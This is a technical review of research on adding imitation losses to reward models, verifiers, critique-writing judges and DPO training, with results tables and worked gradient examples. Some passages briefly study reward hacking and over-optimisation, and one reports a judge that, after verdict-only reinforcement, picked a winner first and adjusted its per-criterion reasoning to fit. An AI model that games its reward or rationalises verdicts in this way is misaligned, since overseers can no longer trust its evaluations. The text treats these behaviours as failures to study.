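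The gains are smaller on unfamiliar data. Among models trained on one dataset and tested on others with the same theme, the combined models beat the ranking-only ones by 0.9 to 2.3 points on average. On related parts of RewardBench, the paper reports average gains of 8.4 points for Phi-2, 6.8 for Mistral base and 7.8 for Mistral Instruct. The Phi-2 figure is mistakenly the sum of the five differences, and their average is 1.7. The Mistral Instruct average depends heavily on one training set of 8,722 pairs, from which the ranking-only model learned so little that it scored 59%. The average gain across the other four sets is 1.6 points.

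The combined models were also better at choosing among new responses. When each Phi-2 reward model picked one of four responses, the one trained with both losses agreed with GPT-4's first choice 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained with the ranking loss alone. Random picking would agree 25% of the time. In reinforcement learning on chat data, GPT-4 increasingly favoured the policy trained with the combined reward model. On safety data, that policy had a clear lead only in the middle of training.

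Liu, Shen and colleagues report two effects that count against the method. A policy loss with a weight of only 0.1 made training much faster but also brought on over-fitting sooner, so they had to stop early. The reward head also favoured text from its own language head. When they compared that language head's responses with those of a separate DPO model of similar quality, the reward head almost always gave the language head's responses a bigger advantage than an outside reward model did. They take this as a sign that the two heads share preferences, which seems right. The rival view of imitation also predicts this kind of bias, since a reward model that overrates text its own language head would write is rewarding familiarity. The test concerned text the network had generated, so it doesn't show whether the same happens with human-written responses that merely resemble the training data.

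### Later tests and current practice

Outside tests have been less favourable. In *GRAM*'s tests, imitation helped an 8-billion-parameter model and harmed a 3-billion-parameter one. On HHH-Alignment, one of the benchmarks used, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 76.0% to 79.7% and lowered the smaller model's from 76.1% to 72.4%.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, included the two-headed model among their baselines. For the original Gemma 2B they largely repeat the figures of Yang and colleagues, so those rows are no replication. Their results for the newer Gemma 2, also with 2 billion parameters, are more useful:

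| Training pairs | Loss | UF | HHH | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40K | Ranking | 74.5% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| 40K | Ranking and imitation | 75.8% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 400K | Ranking | 76.6% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| 400K | Ranking and imitation | 78.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 77.7% |

With the new base model, imitation still helped on every set, but its gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs fell from 8.4 points to 1.3. It also no longer helped more when data was scarce, and on three of the four sets the gain was larger with 400,000 pairs. Changing the base model raised HHH-Alignment accuracy by 14 points without any added loss. Perhaps ranking training does less damage to the representations of a better pretrained network, but one new base model is weak evidence for that.

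Duan and colleagues' own method scores a response by adding up a small number of active, non-negative features, which discourages the model from relying on accidental cues. When they added the imitation loss, the combination did slightly worse than their method alone on Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, with 40,000 pairs on either Gemma model. If both methods guard against the same kind of over-fitting, imitation may add little to theirs.

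The same paper's RM-Bench results bear on the old hope that predicting text would make a reward model rely less on superficial features. In the benchmark's hard subset, the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The ranking-only model got 33.6% of these pairs right, and the model with imitation got 32.0%. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so both models usually gave the longer, better formatted response a higher score. The imitation loss did not reduce this bias in the Gemma 2B network. On the whole benchmark, the two models were level, at 57.3% and 57.1%.

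The nearest successor is *Joint Reward Modeling*, which works on images and trains the language head to write critiques. Its accuracy improved steadily as the weight on the language loss increased, and the ranking loss fell faster than it did without the language loss. Yang and colleagues, who trained the language head to copy responses, found a weight of 0.1 too high. The two losses have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable. But a critique is also a much better target, because it states what is wrong with an image, which is the information the reward head needs.

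Reward models that follow Yang and colleagues' design are still in use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ranked a released version based on Gemma 2 against much larger models. But the added loss has not become standard. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (July 2026) both use the ranking loss alone. Companies that keep their training recipes private may do otherwise.

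*CE-RM* (2026) likewise describes the ranking loss as typical for models that output a score. It does mention a form of imitation in models that write out their judgements, some of which are also trained on general instruction-following examples to help them generalise. These models keep their language head because they need it to write the judgement. Several of the strongest recent reward models are of this type, including the best performer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench in *RLBFF* (2025).

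## Verifiers and reward models that write out their judgements

A verifier is a model that scores whether a solution to a problem is correct. It serves as the reward model in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can label a response by checking its answer instead of asking people which of two responses they prefer. Imitation losses have helped verifiers more consistently than they have helped two-headed models trained on preferences.

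### A verifier that imitates human solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built the early verifier for school mathematics that Lambert's textbook mentions. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on 7,500 problems with solutions written by people. They then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict these labels. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

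Cobbe and colleagues took the score from the language head. They reserved one token in the vocabulary and used its logit, the raw number the head outputs before converting it to a probability. They multiplied this number by one learned parameter, added another, and trained the result to match the label after every token of the solution. The rest of the vocabulary was still available for ordinary text prediction.

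They added an imitation loss with a weight of 1 on the original human solutions, but not on the questions or the generator's correct solutions. Half of the training examples were for imitation, so each human solution appeared about 100 times in a single pass through the generator's solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues compared verifiers with and without the imitation loss and called adding it "a strict improvement". They reason that a better grasp of how solutions are written should help a verifier tell them apart. But their verifiers started from the generator, which had already been trained for two passes over the same human solutions, so the imitation loss gave them no new text. Its benefit must have come from further training on the old text or from preserving what the network had already learned.

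So much repetition would have harmed the generator. After more than a few passes over the data, its 100 attempts at a problem became less varied and were less likely to include a right answer. A verifier doesn't have to write varied solutions, which may be why it could benefit from so much imitation. The imitation loss did not prevent over-optimisation, however. As the 6-billion-parameter verifier was given more solutions to choose from, the share of problems solved rose until there were about 400, and then fell.

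### Scoring by predicting "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, dropped the separate score. Their verifier reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Scoring is then next-token prediction, and models that give their verdicts as text in this way are called generative reward models. The full loss is

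    L = L_verdict + λ L_imitation

where the imitation term covers correct solutions to the training problems. For school mathematics, these came from a language model, with up to 16 correct solutions per problem.

Zhang and colleagues used a default λ of 1/4 for school mathematics. As with the imitation weights in two-headed models, this number does not reliably indicate the relative size of the two terms. They describe λ as setting the mixture of the two kinds of training data, so their code may balance the terms differently from the formula.

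They trained verifiers with λ at zero and at its default on school mathematics and two string tasks, one of which was sorting words alphabetically. On every task, imitation increased the share of problems solved with best-of-n selection. It helped both verifiers that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately and verifiers that wrote out their reasoning first. When they varied λ for a 7-billion-parameter verifier on school mathematics, intermediate values worked best, and too much imitation made its judgements worse.

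Learning to judge also helped the network solve problems. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to write both correct solutions and verifications was more likely to produce at least one right answer in a given number of attempts than one trained only on correct solutions. The gain was larger on the string tasks, where the training verifications were written by a program and flawless, than on school mathematics, where they were written by the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and contained mistakes.

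The method gained more from written reasoning than from imitating solutions. Verifiers trained with imitation that answered without writing out their reasoning did about as well as ordinary verifiers trained without imitation, or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers only on school mathematics and had them choose among 32 solutions to each harder problem. Replacing an ordinary verifier with a reasoning one raised the share of problems solved from 90.6% to 91.1% in elementary mathematics and from 53.0% to 56.1% in college mathematics.

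### Why correct solutions are a good target

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how solving a problem helps with judging it. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus a bundle of two other services, normally $10 each, at a 20% discount. The bundle costs $16, but the solution under review counts only one of the two services and gets $8. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999.

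A network that has learned to write correct solutions should predict "16" where this solution has "8". Judging the solution takes the same calculation, because the network has to detect that "8" is wrong. Judging preferences often doesn't rely on the same calculation as writing the response, for instance when annotators favoured brevity.

Correctness labels are also absolute, whereas a chosen response may only be the better of two wrong answers. A solution with the right final answer is usually worth copying, and it stays correct even if another solution is better written. Training on several correct solutions per problem also teaches the network to spread probability over different wordings, which weakens the objection that imitation penalises good paraphrases. These differences may explain why imitation alone has matched the ranking loss on some tasks with right and wrong answers.

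A solution can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues noted that their labels marked such solutions as correct, but this affected only the verdicts their verifier learned, because people wrote the text it imitated. Zhang and colleagues imitated solutions sampled from a model, so their targets carry a greater risk of bad reasoning. Neither group tried imitating the preferred responses in chat data, so the comparison between solutions and preferred responses as targets rests on separate experiments with different models.

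### Imitating a critique

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can be trained to imitate either the preferred response or a critique. For Tim's problem, it would learn from the preferred response to write a solution that reaches the correct saving of $34, and from a critique to point out that the solution under review included the charge for only one of the two services. A critique can address a rejected response as well as a chosen one.

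Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, combined critiques with an ordinary reward head. Their model reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique with its language head, and then computes a score from all three texts. The loss is the ranking loss plus λ times the imitation loss on the critiques of both responses. Training takes three steps:

1. The network learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
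2. It writes its own critiques of all the training responses, which replace the larger model's.
3. A new reward head and the rest of the network train together on the mixed loss, using the network's own critiques.

Imitation has a different function in the last step from the one it has in the first. If the critiques are fair samples from the network as it was at the start of the step, with distribution p₀, the average imitation loss is

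    entropy of p₀ + KL(p₀, p)

where p is the network's current distribution. The entropy is fixed, so the loss is lowest when p has not moved at all. The term can teach the network nothing new about critiques and only keeps it from forgetting how to write them. Ankner and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for including it.

This design raised average accuracy on RewardBench over ordinary reward models by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the models picked the best of 16 responses to difficult user requests, the win rate rose by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger.

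Those gains depended on step 2. Ankner and colleagues also trained versions whose reward heads learned from the larger model's critiques, though in use these models still relied on their own. Their best-of-16 win rates were 3.31 and 1.56 points lower, below those of the ordinary reward models. A likely reason is that the 405B model had also decided which response in each pair was better, so its critiques were a reliable guide to the label. A reward head trained on them then gives too much weight to critiques written by a weaker model.

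### Copying the form without the substance

A network can learn what a critique looks like without learning to find errors. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to find what percentage of the total work time a songwriter spent editing. The solution correctly adds 4, 2 and 1.5 hours to get 7.5, then wrongly divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. Their verifier caught the bad division and gave the right verdict, but it also marked the addition as incorrect and "corrected" it to the same sum with the same total.

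Keeping only the training critiques with correct verdicts does little to remove such mistakes, because a guessed "Yes" or "No" is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution while it wrote the critiques, which made errors easier to find. Verifiers trained on these critiques did significantly better than verifiers trained on critiques written without a correct solution.

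The quality of critiques matters even when the reward model receives them as input instead of writing them. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from various language models to the preference data. A reward model based on LLaMA 7B scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. A 35-billion-parameter reward model was less sensitive to critique quality, and the weak critiques raised its score from 71.8% to 73.9%.

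Human critiques are not automatically good targets either, because people writing for other people leave out steps that a model may need. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model for images and text that, like Ankner and colleagues' model, writes a critique and then scores the response. Training it to imitate the annotators' brief notes did not improve it significantly, so the researchers expanded the notes before using them as targets.

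### Arguments written for a known verdict

Few preference datasets include critiques. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, generated them and trained a judge purely by imitation. They first used about 40,500 pairs with human feedback to train a separate model that takes a pair and its label and argues why the preferred response is better. They used this model to add arguments to a million labelled pairs. Then they had the judge label 1.5 million new pairs in three rounds, and added arguments for those labels too.

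To avoid stock phrases, they sampled four arguments for each labelled pair and kept the one with the highest value of

    −log p(argument | pair and label) / log p(argument)

Suppose a specific argument has a log-probability of −60 given the pair and −100 without it, and a generic one has −50 and −55. Their values are −0.6 and −0.91, so the rule picks the specific argument, although the generic one is more probable given the pair. The rule selects for relevance to the pair, whether or not the argument is true.

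These texts are justifications by design, since the model that wrote them already had the verdict. The judge that imitates them has to write the argument before it has a verdict. If the arguments open by praising one side, the judge must in effect pick a winner in its first sentence, before it has examined anything.

Even so, the reported results are strong. The table compares three models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama:

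| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, one million labels | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative model, same labels without arguments | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| *GRAM-R²* | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The model in the last row was also trained on 1.5 million extra pairs and given a final round of training on human feedback, so the gain is not due to the arguments alone. Wang, Mu and colleagues point out that their 3-billion-parameter version scores 83.8% on RM-Bench, nearly matching RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge whose training included reinforcement learning. They present imitation as a simpler and less resource-intensive way to get the same result.

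In an outside test reported in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the 3-billion-parameter *GRAM-R²* scored only 64.2% on RM-Bench, almost 20 points below its original score. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored about the same in both papers (81.1% and 81.5%), so a harder benchmark does not explain the drop. A different prompt or released version might explain it. If so, the judge's accuracy depends on details that should matter little once a model has learned to evaluate.

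### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Most recent work trains judges with reinforcement learning. In the usual method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the judge writes several critiques of the same pair of responses. Each critique is rewarded if its verdict matches the label, and training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely. The judge therefore learns from its own text, whereas imitation trains it on text from another source. Imitation also gives the verdict little weight, because a one-token verdict after a 200-token critique is one of 201 terms in the loss.

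Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same base models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement, verdict and agreement with human critiques | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reinforcement, verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
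| Reinforcement, verdict and key points | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made the smaller model worse than it was without training, and helped the larger one less than any form of reinforcement did. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because both methods used the same 12,000 pairs. Reinforcement was ahead there by 4.5 and 1.4 points. Even on new pairs from the dataset that supplied the critiques, imitation raised the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

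The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which uses human critiques without making the judge copy them. A helper model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good evaluation of a given pair should cover. A second helper compares the judge's critique with this list and counts the points it covers correctly (m), misses (u) or gets wrong (e). If the verdict is right, the judge earns an extra reward proportional to

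    2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A critique can earn full marks in any wording, so it isn't penalized for paraphrasing as it would be under imitation. Without this reward, 26% of the 12-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 17% with it.

Rewarding only the verdict has a serious weakness of its own. If two critiques both end in favour of response A, one because of a real error in B and the other because of an invented one, they earn the same reward. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured what happens to the reasoning. Their judge lists criteria for a pair, decides which response is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. It first learned by imitating 20,000 evaluations from a much larger model, and then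 trained with reinforcement on 5,000 other pairs. They compared its evaluations with human feedback:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Agreement on criteria | Correct judgements on shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on the verdict | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on the verdict and the process | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

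Further training by reinforcement on the verdict alone made the judge's verdicts more accurate but its reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge was picking a winner and then adjusting its judgements on the individual criteria to fit. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this decline in reasoning. The judge trained only by imitation reasoned better, but it too was right on fewer than three in five of the criteria it shared with people. A language model computed the two measures of reasoning, so their exact figures deserve less confidence than the verdict accuracies.

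The full method corrected both problems with two additions. During training, reference lists of criteria guided the judge, and a separate model, the probe, checked each of the judge's judgements on single criteria. The probe sees one criterion at a time and never sees the judge's overall verdict, so that verdict cannot bias its checks.

The probe itself was trained to imitate the larger model's verdicts on single criteria. These verdicts were just "A", "B" or "tie", so there was almost no style to copy. A 4-billion-parameter probe trained this way produced a better judge than a 32-billion-parameter probe without this training, by 85.3% to 84.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% to 73.5% on RM-Bench.

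## Adding imitation to direct preference optimization

In DPO, an imitation loss changes the implicit reward and the model's responses at the same time. Developers usually add one because DPO training can make the model less likely to write the responses people preferred, even while it ranks them further above the rejected ones.

### How the chosen response loses probability

With π for the policy and π_ref for the model it started from, the DPO loss for one pair is

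    m = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

    L_DPO = log(1 + exp(−m))

The margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of log π(chosen) and log π(rejected) with respect to the network's parameters. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the parameters by

    η β s (g_c − g_r),   s = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

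The factor s starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's loss into a positive-learning part, which raises the chosen response's probability, and a negative-learning part, which lowers the rejected one's. Both parts act on the same parameters, so each affects both responses:

    change in log π(chosen)    ≈ η β s (|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)
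    change in log π(rejected)  ≈ η β s (g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)
    change in the gap          ≈ η β s |g_c − g_r|²

The last expression is never negative, so a small step doesn't narrow the gap. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected one's has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5. In units of ηβs, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected one's by −7.5, so the gap widens by 7.

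Such pairs are easy to find, because both responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) credits *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) with first observing the problem. *Smaug* points to mathematical pairs in which a single token determines which response is right, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

### Two policies with the same margin

Suppose each response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100 under the starting model, and β is 0.1. The table compares two ways training could end.

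| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −120 | −90 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −160 | −130 |
| Implicit reward of chosen response | −2 | +1 |
| Implicit reward of rejected response | −6 | −3 |
| Margin | 4 | 4 |
| DPO loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Imitation loss, averaged over tokens | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The typical probability of a token in the chosen response was 0.37 at the start. It is 0.30 under policy A and 0.41 under policy B. These differences multiply over 100 tokens, so policy A is about 500 million times less likely than the starting model to write the chosen response, and policy B is 22,000 times more likely. Both policies have the same DPO loss and the same factor s, but adding an averaged imitation loss with a weight of 1 makes the total loss 1.218 for policy A and 0.918 for policy B.

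Adding a summed imitation loss with weight μ increases the change in the chosen response's log-probability by ημ|g_c|². With the gradients of length 1 and 3, the log-probability stops falling once μ exceeds 0.5βs, which is 0.025 at the start of training. For a 100-token response, a weight of 1 on the averaged loss is equivalent to μ = 0.01, so the chosen response would still lose probability at first. It would begin to recover when s dropped below 0.2, at a margin of about 1.4.

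The same step also adds ημ g_c · g_r to the rejected response's log-probability. In this example, that increase is larger than the chosen response's, so imitation alone would narrow the gap between the two. The ranking loss has to keep the rejected response's log-probability down.

*Smaug* instead subtracts from the margin a penalty for any log-probability that the chosen response has lost relative to the starting model. With a penalty coefficient of 1, policy A's margin falls from 4 to 2 and its loss rises from 0.018 to 0.127, while policy B's loss doesn't change. Unlike an imitation loss, the penalty disappears once the chosen response is as likely as it was at the start.

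### Starting from a model that has already imitated the chosen responses

Practitioners often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and then use the result as π_ref. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that after this step the fall is to be expected. Their argument rests on an identity. If y is a response sampled from π_ref, then

    average of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β KL(π_ref, π)

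A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The average implicit reward of the starting model's own responses therefore drops below zero as soon as training changes the policy. Suppose π_ref gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. If fine-tuning has made π_ref match the distribution of chosen responses, those responses are in effect samples from π_ref, so their average implicit reward must also fall.

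Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning before DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero. They warn that DPO from a fine-tuned model moves probability away from all the responses in the data and towards responses the data do not contain.

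The identity holds for every policy, whatever loss produced it, so it also limits what an imitation loss can do. If π_ref matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly, imitation could only pull the policy back towards π_ref, and could not make new chosen responses more likely on average than they were under π_ref. If the probability of the chosen responses in the training pairs rises, either the earlier fine-tuning ended before π_ref matched that distribution or the model is memorizing those responses.

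### Where the lost probability goes

When a chosen response becomes less probable, other responses must become more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

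They found both kinds in a very small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
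|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |

With one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicting examples nor long shared passages can be the cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues explain the effect through the language head, which stores a list of numbers for each token and multiplies it by the hidden representation to get the token's score. The ranking gradient moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated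 or opposite token.

A toy version with two numbers per token shows how. Let the first number stand for negation, and give "No" the list (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), so each update makes the representation less negative:

| Representation | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), at the start | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
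| (0, 3) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 20 |
| (−1, 4) | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 148 |

The ranking of "No" over "Never" improves in every row, yet the model ends up answering "Yes". In the middle row, an imitation gradient for "No" would be (1.93, 0.02), which points back towards negation. Following it would move probability from "Yes" to both "No" and "Never", and the ranking loss would then be needed to keep "Never" unlikely.

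The same thing can happen in safety training. To train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin, Malladi and colleagues had each model respond twice to each prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

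Adding an imitation loss prevented the drop. Removing the pairs that caused it worked better. To find them, the researchers computed a similarity score for each pair,

    H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

where H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden representations from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. This has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, with representations in place of gradients. When they ran DPO on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores always lost more probability on the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which *Smaug* had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the loss.

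Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than the imitation loss did. This filtering discards most of the data, and keeping much more than 15% of the pairs brought the problem back. Human-labeled pairs of responses from a varied set of models avoided the problem without imitation or filtering. Imitation is therefore useful when a developer can't choose the pairs, but in this setting it only partly substituted for pairs whose two responses really differ.

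### Reasoning problems

The strongest evidence for the added loss comes from problems with checkable answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had the model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of school mathematics problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, up to ten pairs per problem. If the model never got a problem right, they used the human solution as the chosen one.

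They trained on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs with the DPO loss plus an imitation loss averaged over tokens. They gave the imitation loss a weight of 1, after trying weights from 0.25 to 2. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
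| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitation of chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitation first, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO and imitation together | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss beat DPO by 11.3 points and imitation by 7.9, so each part contributed. On MATH, imitation alone gave most of the gain, and DPO added only 0.9 points. DPO gave most of the gain on ARC-Challenge, where the combined loss beat imitation followed by DPO by 1.3 points, a difference that could be chance on a test of 1,172 questions.

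The fourth row shows that the timing of imitation matters. Models trained with DPO after imitation scored lower on both mathematical tests than models trained with imitation alone. Training with both losses at once gave 73.1% on GSM8K, whether or not the model had imitated the chosen solutions beforehand.

Pang and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them, and more likely with the combined loss. Under imitation alone, the rejected solutions rose in log-probability almost as much as the chosen ones, which fits the gradient calculation above. The falling probability of chosen solutions can't fully explain DPO's poor results, because on MATH they became very slightly more likely under DPO and accuracy still did not improve.

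Each later round used new solutions from the latest model. Accuracy reached 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds, and 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH after three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after a second round. The results from multiple rounds do not isolate the effect of imitation, because only the combined loss was used for more than one round.

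Pang and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of training. Their pairs came mostly from the model itself, so it already gave both solutions a reasonable probability. They say it is unclear whether the added loss is necessary when the responses come from other models. They also leave open whether it helps on general instructions with no clear best answer.

### Chat training

Liu and colleagues tested the loss on that kind of instruction. They followed two public recipes for chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and changed only the loss. They set the coefficient η to 0.005, and the formula also multiplies it by β, so the weight on the summed imitation loss is even smaller. With both recipes, the chosen responses had clearly higher log-probabilities with imitation than without it.

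| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with imitation | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by GPT-4 on held-out prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Models trained with the added loss scored higher every time, but the gains are small. The first row uses 150 comparisons per series, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own earlier answers. The Gemma models score almost the same on this benchmark.

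Imitation produced a clearer gain in mathematics. In a further test on the Gemma series, Liu and colleagues trained on a general mixture of preference data, averaging the imitation loss over tokens and giving it a weight of 0.2. The resulting model scored 49.9% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 45.3%, almost the same as the starting model's 45.4%. The model trained with imitation also did better on easy science questions (79.1% against 75.7%), but not on harder ones or on a standard test of Python programming.

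Several other losses have imitation built in. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) is DPO without the reference model, plus an imitation loss:

    L_CPO = log(1 + exp(−β [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)])) − λ log π(chosen)

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) is mainly an imitation loss, averaged over tokens, with a ranking term added at weight λ. The ranking term compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the chosen and rejected responses, where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. SLiC-HF and RRHF, both from 2023, combine imitation with ranking losses that drop to zero once the chosen response scores far enough above the rejected one.

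Meng and colleagues compared these losses with DPO and with their own method, SimPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability of a response as its reward, without a reference model or an imitation loss. They trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on chat preferences, a lightly fine-tuned base model and a finished chat model, and tuned every method separately. The table averages their results over these four starting points.

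| Method | Imitation loss | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | – | 14.4% | 45.9% |
| DPO | No | 25.1% | 37.6% |
| SimPO | No | 30.1% | 34.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 18.3% | 46.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | 20.0% | 48.4% |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 18.6% | 47.2% |
| RRHF | Yes | 20.1% | 38.2% |

All four methods with imitation did worse on chat than the five without it that Meng and colleagues tested, which were DPO, SimPO and three others that averaged 20.5% to 25.9%. In mathematics, three of the four kept or slightly improved on the starting models' accuracy, while DPO lost 8 points and SimPO lost 11. Imitation doesn't always preserve accuracy, though, because RRHF's fell to 4.8% when training began from one of the starting models.

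Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO preserved accuracy on GSM8K largely because of its imitation loss. Another possible explanation is that imitation kept the models close to where they started, so that they learned less about the preferences and lost less mathematical ability. This explanation fits most of the averages, but not all of ORPO's results. Starting from the Mistral base model, ORPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 42.2%, which a loss that only restrained the model could not have done.

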